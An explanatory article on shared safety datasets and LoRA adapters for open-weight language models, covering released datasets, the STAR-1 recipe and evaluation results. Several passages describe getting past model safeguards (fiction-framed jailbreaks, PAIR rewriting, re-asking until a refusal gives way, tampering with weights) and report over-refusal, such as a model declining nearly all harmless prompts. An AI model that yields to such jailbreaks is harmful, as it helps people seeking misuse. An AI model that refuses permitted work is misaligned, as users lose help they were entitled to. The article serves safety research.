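# Shared alignment datasets and adapters for open-weight AI models

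## What shared alignment data is and what it is meant to fix

Shared alignment data is training material that one group publishes so that many developers can use it to make their AI models refuse harmful requests and behave well. It is usually a safety dataset, which pairs prompts with safe answers, preferences between answers, or rules for grading answers. It can also be an adapter, a small file of changes to a model's internal numbers that a developer can add or remove. Its proponents intend it for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Many of these models are released with weak safety training, and others lose the effects of theirs when somebody trains them further.

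### Open-weight models in late 2026

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, and closed-weight, or closed, if the developer keeps them on private servers and sells access through a website or programming interface. Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none of them came with the description of its training data that the definition requires. Someone who builds on such a model usually cannot look up which safety examples it was trained on.

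A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses most of the safety tools that a closed developer relies on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update, outside testers found that the closed model GPT-4o flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Whoever runs an open model can also switch off any filters that check requests and answers from outside the model. Any safety that an open model keeps therefore has to be trained into its weights.

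Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The strongest American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. In Amazon's comparison at release (Amazon, 2026), Ergo beat seven other open-weight models on all three of the company's internal tests, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public tests. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers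 had built seven of those eight.

How far open-weight models trail the best closed models depends on what is measured. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best closed model publicly available 93 days earlier, and Ergo matched the best from 177 days earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until the next release; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. It also excludes any models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

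The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *The Epoch Brief*, but warned that some scores rested on only a few tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three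 new simulations as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. AISI concluded that its July estimate had broadly held.

### Where a model's safety training comes from

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Some developers give selected data extra weight in the last part of pretraining, which they call midtraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question about making a nerve agent, a plausible continuation may be an answer.

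Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and, if the developer has trained it to, refuses harmful ones. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In SFT, the dataset contains example answers for the model to imitate. Training lowers −log p(answer | prompt), where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. If the example answer to the nerve-agent question is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that question. With enough varied examples, it also becomes more likely to refuse similar requests that aren't in the dataset.

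Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, so the developer can show the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate. This is useful against over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model should answer a question about which cleaning products must never be mixed, and a preference pair can rank the helpful answer above a needless refusal.

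A safety dataset for reinforcement learning consists of prompts and grading rules. It need not contain answers, because the model writes its own, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this method. These models write out a reasoning trace before the final answer. Users of an open model can read the trace, so a refusal in the final answer is not much use if the trace already contains the harmful instructions.

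Testers check whether this worked by sending the model a set of harmful requests and measuring the share it answers, called the attack success rate (ASR). A lower rate means a safer model.

People usually modify an open-weight instruct model further after its release. A hospital may fine-tune it on clinical notes, a hobbyist may merge it with another model, and either may publish the resulting derivative for others to change again. Casper and colleagues note that this chain of modification and redistribution often crosses national borders and makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. The company that did the original safety training may not know that a given derivative exists.

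### One artifact for many models

Good safety data is expensive to produce. Someone has to decide what the model should refuse, write thousands of prompts and answers, include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and check everything. A team of four people fine-tuning a model for farmers probably can't afford this, although a large laboratory can. The proposal is to create the data once and share it for free.

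Suppose a dataset costs $500,000 to write, and applying it to one model and testing the result costs $5,000 (both figures are invented). Twenty developers working separately would spend $10 million on writing alone. If they shared one dataset, they would spend $600,000 in total. This saving depends on keeping the cost of applying and testing the data low. If the data has to be rewritten for every model, because examples that teach one model to refuse harmful requests teach another to refuse everything, most of the saving is lost.

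A developer can apply a shared dataset by fine-tuning all the weights, but an adapter is cheaper. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together they give a matrix of the same shape as W, and the adapted layer uses the sum:

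W' = W + BA

B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter has about 131,000 numbers for this layer, less than one per cent of the number in W. When a list x of 4,096 numbers reaches the layer, A reduces it to 16 numbers, B expands those back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to Wx. The adapter can therefore shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, and this limit is called its rank. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Leaving out BA after training restores the original model. For a model with 32 layers and four matrices the size of W in each, the whole adapter has 16.8 million numbers, which take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number.

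Developers can share a dataset more widely than an adapter, because a dataset is text and anyone can train any language model on it. An adapter consists of corrections to one particular model's weight matrices. These corrections can't be added to matrices of a different shape. If another model's matrices have the same shape but came from a separate training run, the corrections can be added, but they change weights that play a different role. An adapter can therefore be shared only within a model family, a group of models with the same architecture and starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Even within a family, somebody has to check how far each derivative's weights have moved from that checkpoint.

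### Three different problems

People recommend shared alignment data to fix three largely different problems that all result in a model that helps with things it should not.

Some developers release a capable model with little or no safety training, for lack of money, time or interest. GLM-5.3 comes close to this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. AISI, which sells no models, similarly found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers could get round this by asking again a few times. Shared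 data can be tested as a remedy by applying it to a model with poor safety training and measuring the attack success rate, over-refusal and general usefulness before and after.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes only wants a better tool for its doctors, but fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals. Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the modifications that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe to begin with. To test for this, the tester extends the previous test by fine-tuning the model on ordinary data after applying the safety data, then measuring again. The person doing the fine-tuning also wants the model to stay safe and would probably mix in some safety examples if somebody supplied them.

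Someone who has a model's weights may want to remove its refusals on purpose. They can pick the method, try repeatedly and discard any adapter that gets in the way. Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or internal states that weakens its safeguards, whether accidental or deliberate. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful. It is a matter of degree, since determined testers have stripped the safeguards from the open models they tried.

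Evidence about one of these problems does not settle the others. A dataset that lowers a model's attack success rate from 60 per cent to 5 has dealt with missing safety work on that model, but the result doesn't show how the same model will behave after a month of fine-tuning on support tickets. Safety training can still help a developer who had none, even if an attacker can undo it in an afternoon, because most of that developer's users aren't attackers. Overlooking this is at least as common as reading too much into a low attack success rate. Research on open-weight safety adds to the confusion by concentrating on tampering. Casper and colleagues leave ordinary safety fine-tuning out of their sixteen open problems because, they say, it raises no issues peculiar to open models. That is reasonable for their paper, but it excludes much of the case for shared data.

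### The safety floor

Even a dataset that works on every model may do little to reduce misuse, depending on who applies it. The safety floor is the safety level of the least safe models in wide use. The table gives the ASR of five hypothetical popular models of roughly equal ability in three cases: before any shared data exists, after the makers of models A to D have applied it, and after only the maker of model E has applied it.

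| Model | Before | A to D apply the data | Only E applies the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| E | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Average | 33% | 23.6% | 21% |
| Least safe model | 90% | 90% | 40% |

When the makers of models A to D apply the data, the average improves by more than nine points but the floor stays the same. Someone looking for help with a crime can still use model E, and better data would not change that, because E's maker never adopts it. When only E's maker applies the data, the average is slightly lower than in the first case, but the floor moves from 90 per cent to 40, and model D becomes the least safe of the five.

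The average still matters to people who aren't looking for the worst model. Someone in distress who uses an app built on model C is better off if C has had the training, however model E would have replied. For deliberate misuse, the worst model is a better measure than the average, provided it is capable enough to be worth choosing.

The floor can also affect what other companies release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the American developer decided to publish its Inkling models. The company considered several factors, including what Inkling could do after fine-tuning meant to make it as harmful as possible. Its main question was whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it concluded that they probably would not. But when new models are compared with existing ones in this way, every capable model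 with poor safeguards makes it easier for the next one to pass.

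## Safety datasets already released and how they have been reused

Since 2022, Anthropic, Peking University, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle) and the chip company NVIDIA have each published tens or hundreds of thousands of safety examples. The harmful prompts in these collections are still useful, but many of the answers are not, because weak models wrote them. People who built new datasets from old ones usually kept the prompts and replaced the answers.

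### Preference data from 2022 to 2024

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the oldest of these releases, is named for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". RLHF is a kind of preference training in which a second model learns to predict people's choices and then scores the first model's answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models that offered two replies at every turn. Workers picked the better reply in the helpfulness task, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

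The labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers around 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Workers were also told to pick the more harmful reply, which made conversations worse as they went on, so the dataset has few examples of a model handling a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers pick the better reply instead. Training on HH-RLHF today would mostly teach a model to prefer the less bad of two answers from 2022.

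The same paper contains an early argument for shared alignment data. It suggests that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could write a high-quality preference dataset for everyone to use. It also recommends that companies keep alignment data separate from commercial data, so that they cannot use privacy as an excuse for withholding the alignment data.

*BeaverTails*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University (2023), uses the opening questions from a collection of attack prompts that Anthropic had also published. A small model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times. More than 70 crowdworkers then marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The rankings are separate because the most helpful answer can also be the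 most harmful, as when someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine. The dataset contains 99,734 distinct pairs on 16,851 prompts. Its advertised size of 333,963 labelled pairs counts each pair about three times, once for each worker who labelled it.

In June 2024 the group replaced BeaverTails with a larger dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It added three levels of severity, and people and AI models labelled the data together. Language models also wrote most of the prompts, including 14 per cent from a model built without refusals. The researchers trained the same three Alpaca models on each dataset, and the versions trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gave the more harmless answer in roughly 87 to 92 per cent of comparisons. However, the researchers were testing their own dataset. Alpaca models also have almost no safety training, so a current instruct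 model that already refuses most plain requests has much less to gain.

### Ai2's jailbreak data and training mixes

By 2024, many chat models refused plainly worded harmful requests, and attackers relied on jailbreaks. These are prompts written to get past a refusal, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. In June 2024, Ai2 released two datasets to address jailbreaks.

WildJailbreak has 262,000 prompts with answers. Ai2 searched logs of real conversations for tricks users had tried for getting around a model's safeguards, sorted them into tactics with GPT-4's help, and applied a few randomly chosen tactics to plainly worded harmful requests. It disguised harmless requests in the same way so that a model trained on the data would not learn to refuse anything oddly worded. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) combined WildJailbreak with about 300,000 general examples for its training experiments.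 The team first deleted general examples containing stock refusals such as "As an AI language model", which might have contradicted the new refusals. Anyone who adds safety data to an existing training set has to do the same clean-up.

Ai2 made WildGuardMix to train a guard model, a separate model that flags unsafe requests and answers. Its labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024, *WildGuard*). The refusal label is needed to detect over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are equally harmless, so harm labels can't distinguish them. GPT-4 labelled much of the training data. When people checked 500 items, they agreed with GPT-4 on 95 per cent of the refusal labels and 92 per cent of the prompt-harm labels, but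 only 82 per cent of the response-harm labels.

Ai2 then used both datasets to train its own chat models. Tülu 3, a fully documented post-training recipe from November 2024, has a supervised fine-tuning set of about 939,000 examples. About 111,000 of them, almost 12 per cent, are for safety: 50,000 each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and 11,000 from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline or question for reasons such as a false premise. Ai2 used a nearly identical mix for the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which it published with their full training data, code and logs. Its current release, Olmo 3, from late 2025, draws on the same three safety sources, and the data for its reasoning models adds reasoning traces, which the older datasets lack.

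Training on jailbreak prompts does not guarantee a good score on them. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results on a WildJailbreak test set, with the WildGuard model as judge. Versions of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe outputs for as few as 17.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, while responding properly to more than 99 per cent of the harmless ones. One model in Ai2's comparison was safe on 99.6 per cent of the harmful prompts but responded properly to only 5.7 per cent of the harmless ones, so it was refusing nearly everything.

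### NVIDIA's data and the licence problem

NVIDIA's main safety dataset is called Aegis 2.0 in the research paper and Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 on Hugging Face. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*AEGIS2.0*, 2025) designed it to train guard models that companies could sell. They found that none of the comparable training sets allowed this. For example, 85 per cent of WildGuardMix's training data came from GPT-4, and BeaverTails contains answers from Alpaca, which was trained on the output of OpenAI models. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing models. Training on a dataset can therefore be a legal risk for a company even if the dataset has a permissive licence, as WildGuardMix does.

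NVIDIA avoided this by generating answers with models whose output it could use. It took prompts from HH-RLHF and three other public collections and had Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open-weight model, answer them. Mistral complied with so many harmful requests that the dataset had hardly any refusals, so the team generated 5,200 refusals with Google's Gemma 2. It prompted Gemma for several kinds, including refusals that offered other help or explained the possible consequences. Twelve annotators labelled whole conversations, with about 74 per cent agreement. A jury of three language models then judged the responses in conversations that the annotators had marked unsafe.

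NVIDIA has since published a third version, for which it adapted and translated the English data into eight more languages. It uses this version to train a multilingual guard model that covers 23 categories of harm.

| Dataset | Publisher and date | Size | Contents | Source of labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic, 2022 | about 162,000 comparisons | conversations with a preferred and a rejected reply | crowdworkers | MIT |
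| BeaverTails | Peking University, 2023 | 99,734 distinct pairs; 361,903 comparisons | answers with harm labels and two rankings | crowdworkers | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Peking University, 2024 | 265,000 pairs; 166,800 comparisons | as BeaverTails, plus severity | people and AI | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |
| WildJailbreak | Ai2, 2024 | 262,000 pairs | plain and disguised prompts with answers | AI | ODC-BY |
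| WildGuardMix | Ai2, 2024 | 92,000 items | prompts and responses with three labels | mostly GPT-4; people for the test set | ODC-BY |
| Tülu 3, safety part | Ai2, 2024 | about 111,000 examples | prompts with answers to imitate | mostly AI | ODC-BY, with exceptions |
| Nemotron Content Safety V2 | NVIDIA, 2025 | 34,248 items | prompts and responses with harm categories | people and AI | CC BY 4.0 |
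| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA, 2025 | 386,661 items | as V2, in nine languages | AI, starting from V2 | CC BY 4.0 |

### NVIDIA's safety recipe

NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* (2025) is the closest precedent for shared alignment data as a finished product. It was a free package of code and instructions, which NVIDIA called a recipe, for making any open-weight model safer. The user tests the model, trains it on a blend of safety datasets, tests it again, and then deploys it behind NVIDIA's filters.

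In the training step, the user takes prompts from the datasets and has the target model, or a closely related one, write the responses. NVIDIA calls this on-policy training. It suits a shared dataset because every model can use the same prompts while the answers stay in each model's own style and format. It also requires computing time and some way of discarding bad answers. NVIDIA asks for eight of its H100 or A100 data-centre chips, which a small team would have to rent.

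NVIDIA's descriptions of the recipe are not fully consistent. The recipe page mentions a blend of four datasets but lists six, without identifying the four. It names only supervised fine-tuning as the training method, whereas the company's blog post also mentions reinforcement learning. Anyone repeating the work would have to get these details from the code.

According to the blog post, NVIDIA raised content safety by 6 percentage points, from 88 to 94 per cent, and security by 7 points, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The unsafe share in the content-safety test therefore fell by half, from 12 per cent to 6.

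The security score rose from 56 to 63 per cent. It comes from garak, a program that tries many known attacks, called probes, on a model. The score is the percentage of probes on which the model does better than average. If most models do badly on a probe, a model can fail it often and still be above average, so a score of 63 doesn't mean that the model resisted 63 per cent of attacks.

NVIDIA names the model only as a "baseline open-weights model", so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or tell whether the model started with good safety training. Half of the content-safety evaluation used test prompts from NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety V2, which the recipe also lists among its datasets, and a judge from NVIDIA's family of guard models. The other half used WildGuard's test set and judge, which makes it a better check, but NVIDIA published only the combined figure. It also gave no figure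 for over-refusal. A model can halve its unsafe answers by refusing more requests of all kinds, and the accuracy tests NVIDIA mentions would not necessarily catch this.

NVIDIA stopped maintaining the recipe on 22 April 2026, less than a year after creating the project. A few days earlier, its page on GitHub, where programmers share code, had 39 stars, a rough sign of interest, and other users had made nine copies. In its notice, NVIDIA recommends three of its other tools, which scan models for weaknesses, filter their inputs and outputs, and generate training data. None of them is a ready-made way to retrain a model for safety. These figures are not evidence that free data and instructions, even from a company as prominent as NVIDIA, led many developers to do safety training they would otherwise have skipped. More people may have used the recipe than the figures suggest, since a company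 can download the code without leaving a public trace.

### Who has reused the data

Reuse is easiest to trace between datasets. BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Nemotron Content Safety V2 all include prompts written by Anthropic's crowdworkers. WildGuardMix also includes the Anthropic prompts found in NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset and in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a small academic dataset from 2023. In each case, the builders used prompts but not the original answers.

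The datasets in the table share many prompts, so together they contain fewer distinct prompts than their combined size suggests. A developer who merged them would have to remove the duplicates. Overlap can also inflate test scores. If a team trains a model on one collection and tests it on another that includes prompts from the same source, the model may have already seen some of the test prompts.

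Researchers routinely use the older datasets to test training methods. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) trained a reward model, which scores answers, on 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and two scoring models that the Peking University group had released. Few of the models trained in such experiments are released publicly.

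The best-documented downloadable chat models trained on this data are Ai2's own. NVIDIA's dataset has been reused for longer in guard models. The company's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* is Google's Gemma 3 retrained on V2 and a dataset about keeping to permitted topics. Its *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) lists V2 among its references, and its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (June 2026) still sorts unsafe content into V2's categories. A guard model runs outside the chat model, so this reuse doesn't change the chat model's weights.

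Nobody appears to have counted how many released models were trained on any of these datasets. A count would be difficult because so few developers fully describe their training data. Download figures would be a poor substitute because they combine students, researchers and companies. Without a count, funders cannot tell whether developers whose models have poor safety training ignore the free data or use it without success, and these two problems need different remedies.

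### Published specifications as raw material

Some companies also share the behaviour specifications behind their safety training. These describe in prose how a model should act and contain no training examples. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new one for Claude, which it calls a constitution. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic released it under CC0, which waives copyright, so anyone may copy, change or train on it without asking. OpenAI had released its Model Spec under CC0 in February 2025.

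A developer can turn such a text into data by picking a passage and having a language model invent situations in which it matters. A model then responds to each situation with the passage in its prompt, and a grader discards responses that don't fit the passage. The developer deletes the passage from the prompts before training, so that the new model learns to follow the passage without seeing it.

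The specification saves the developer from settling difficult questions of conduct from scratch, such as what to tell someone who asks about the lethal dose of a medicine. The developer still has to edit it, because Anthropic wrote its constitution for a model that it runs and monitors itself. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers needs different rules about who may give the model instructions. CC0 covers only the text of the specification. If the developer uses a closed model to write the examples, that model provider's terms apply to those examples. NVIDIA found this problem with data from GPT-4.

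### Training data that open models repeat

Developers who publish a model's weights may unintentionally share part of its alignment data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open-weight models repeat much of their post-training data. In the paper, "alignment data" includes maths and reasoning exercises as well as safety examples.

Their method uses the special marker that begins each user turn in post-training data. The researchers gave the model this marker with nothing after it, and the model generated a user question and an answer. They repeated this a million times with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and searched its 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

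Estimates of how much OLMo 2 had memorised depended on how the texts were compared. Earlier studies mostly compared strings of characters, which suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with the same wording and solution but changed the incorrect options. The two texts scored 0.70 for matching characters, below the usual memorisation threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 for similarity of meaning. By the researchers' conservative estimate, character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted.

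The extracted examples also worked as training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 of them, after some filtering, and compared it with the same base model fine-tuned on the original data. The two scored about the same on most of eight benchmarks, but the model trained on the extracted examples did worse on competition maths (17 per cent against 21) and much worse on following precise instructions (50 against 66). A similar experiment with reinforcement learning recovered most of the gains on four maths tests, even though such training does not directly teach a model to reproduce its prompts.

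This suggests that a team could obtain safety data by sampling conversations from a well-behaved open model and keeping those in which it handles a harmful request sensibly. The team could then use them to train a model that has had no safety work. It would need only the first model's weights, not the developer's dataset, although the model's licence might forbid the practice. Barbero and colleagues did not try this. None of their benchmarks measured refusals, and the model reproduced some parts of its training data far more faithfully than others, so it isn't known whether this method would produce a useful number of safety examples. Harmful requests may also be rare among the questions a model generates when prompted with only the user marker. A team could instead give the well-behaved model questions from the existing prompt collections and keep its answers.

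## Writing a safety dataset and testing it on several models

A team can write a new safety dataset by taking harmful prompts from existing collections, having a capable model answer them under written rules, and keeping only the best answers. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning models in *STAR-1* and kept just 1,000 examples. Their dataset, also called STAR-1, is a useful case because they describe each step in detail and other groups have since tried it on other models.

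### Building STAR-1

Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 prompts from 18 public sources. About nine-tenths came from WildJailbreak, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. These collections borrow from one another, so most of the pool was repetition. The team removed prompts that shared a run of words with another prompt, then those with similar vocabulary, and then those with similar meaning according to an embedding model. This left 40,961 prompts, less than 8 per cent of the pool. The team also removed prompts that resembled questions in its planned tests. The extended version of the paper, *STAR-1* (2025), gives the thresholds. For example, sharing eight consecutive words with a test question was enough to exclude a prompt.

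The team then wrote eight short policies, one for each category of harm, such as self-harm, privacy or crime. Each policy states its aim and lists about three rules. The violence policy requires the model to refuse to help plan an attack but allows historical facts about battles. The self-harm policy requires it to refuse to give instructions, express sympathy and provide helpline details. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into these categories, and the team dropped any that fitted none of them. Some of the dropped prompts were harmless, and others concerned matters that countries treat differently, such as political controversies. STAR-1 therefore covers only requests that nearly everyone would call harmful, and developers who need a position on disputed requests have to work it out separately.

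DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, wrote the answers. The team gave it each prompt with the policies for that prompt's categories, and told it to cite the relevant rules in its reasoning trace before deciding whether to refuse, help in a safe way or comply. In one example, a user wants to find out where some witnesses live in order to threaten them. In the trace, R1 identifies the harassment policy, notes that its first rule requires a refusal, considers offering safe help and decides against it. The training example contains the prompt, the trace and the answer but not the policy, so a model trained on it has to recall the rule unaided. OpenAI had introduced this approach in 2024 as "deliberative alignment", but did not publish its data.

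GPT-4o scored every example from 0 to 10 for safety, for citing only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning that matched the answer. Just 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing the rarer kinds, the team calculated a number for each remaining example x:

P(x) = p_s(x) × p_c(x)

Here p_s is the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source as x, and p_c is the share in the same category of harm. If either share was below average, P was zero. The team removed the example with the highest P, recalculated P for the rest, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were left. Suppose 40 per cent of the examples come from BeaverTails and 30 per cent concern crime. A BeaverTails example about crime then has a P of 0.12 and is removed early, while an example from a source with only a few examples has a P of zero and stays.

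Language models wrote and scored all the answers, so a small team could repeat the process. A team that wants such a dataset for commercial use may have to, because Wang and colleagues released STAR-1 for non-commercial research only.

### Results on five reasoning models

Wang and colleagues trained five distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. These models reason well but answer many harmful requests, so they are a clear case of missing safety work. Each model was trained for five passes through the 1,000 examples, or 40 weight updates. The table shows each model's average ASR on four safety tests and its average score on five tests of maths, coding and science.

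| DeepSeek-distilled model | ASR before | ASR after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.2% | 9.7% | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 54.6% | 6.7% | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.3% | 5.4% | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 35.5% | 4.4% | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 31.6% | 3.9% | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The ASR fell by 40 percentage points on average. All five models ended up safer than the ordinary instruct models of the same size and family, whose ASRs were between 12 and 19 per cent. The average reasoning score fell by about one point, but that figure is rough because one of the five tests, the AIME 2024 maths competition, has only 30 questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's 6.7-point drop on that test amounts to two questions.

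STAR-1 gives much less protection against a persistent attacker. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the trained models with PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers it. Neither model answered any of the 50 requests in their original form. After PAIR rewrote them, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 42 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model answered 46 per cent.

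### What the reasoning traces should contain

Zhang and colleagues also examined why some safety data fails to make reasoning models safer. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and had DeepSeek-R1 answer the resulting 4,000 prompts without special instructions. A guard model identified the safe responses, and the researchers trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 1,000 of them. The trained model's average ASR over three tests (plain requests, persuasive rewordings and PAIR) was 38 per cent, down only from 63 per cent before training.

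The cause was a pattern in R1's traces that the researchers call weak vacillation. For example, R1 would decide not to explain how to make a bomb, but then debate whether to keep playing the character that the jailbreak had asked for. A model trained on such traces learns to go along with part of a jailbreak. The traces contain nothing harmful, so the guard model did not remove them. Their share of the data doubled from 33 to 66 per cent after filtering, because the guard model removed other kinds of bad example. In a comparison using sets of 250 examples, removing every other risky pattern left the ASR at about 45 per cent, and removing weak vacillation as well cut it to 21 per cent.

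Discarding all the risky traces afterwards would have left 6.6 per cent of the data. The team instead told R1 to refuse immediately, in both trace and answer, and not to look for other ways to fulfil the request. Training on a thousand examples written under these instructions brought the ASR down to 6.7 per cent.

Long traces were unnecessary. The examples written under the new instructions averaged about 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while short ones by GPT-4o averaged about 155 and gave an ASR of 7.3 per cent. Some reasoning was still necessary. Using a stock refusal with an empty trace did not lower the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR at all. Empty traces did make Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model from Alibaba, very safe, but its score on a coding test dropped from 64 to 26.

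Wang and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning traces from STAR-1 made it more effective for ordinary instruct models, which answer without a trace, but less effective for reasoning models. Training on STAR-1 cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15 per cent to 8.6, while training on the same examples without traces cut it to 2.3. Across three distilled reasoning models, deleting the traces raised the ASR by 18.5 points on average. A shared dataset of finished answers therefore needs at least two versions, one with traces and one without.

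### How many examples to use, and how many harmless ones

An early experiment suggested that a small safety dataset would be enough. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 general examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. They took the harmful prompts from Anthropic's collection of attacks and had GPT-3.5 write the answers, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models much less harmful and hardly changed their scores on general tests.

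After training on 2,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model also refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues had not included similar harmless questions in the training data to balance the refusals. They also found that a model trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than one trained on such instructions. Mixing both forms worked well, so a dataset should vary the phrasing as well as the subject.

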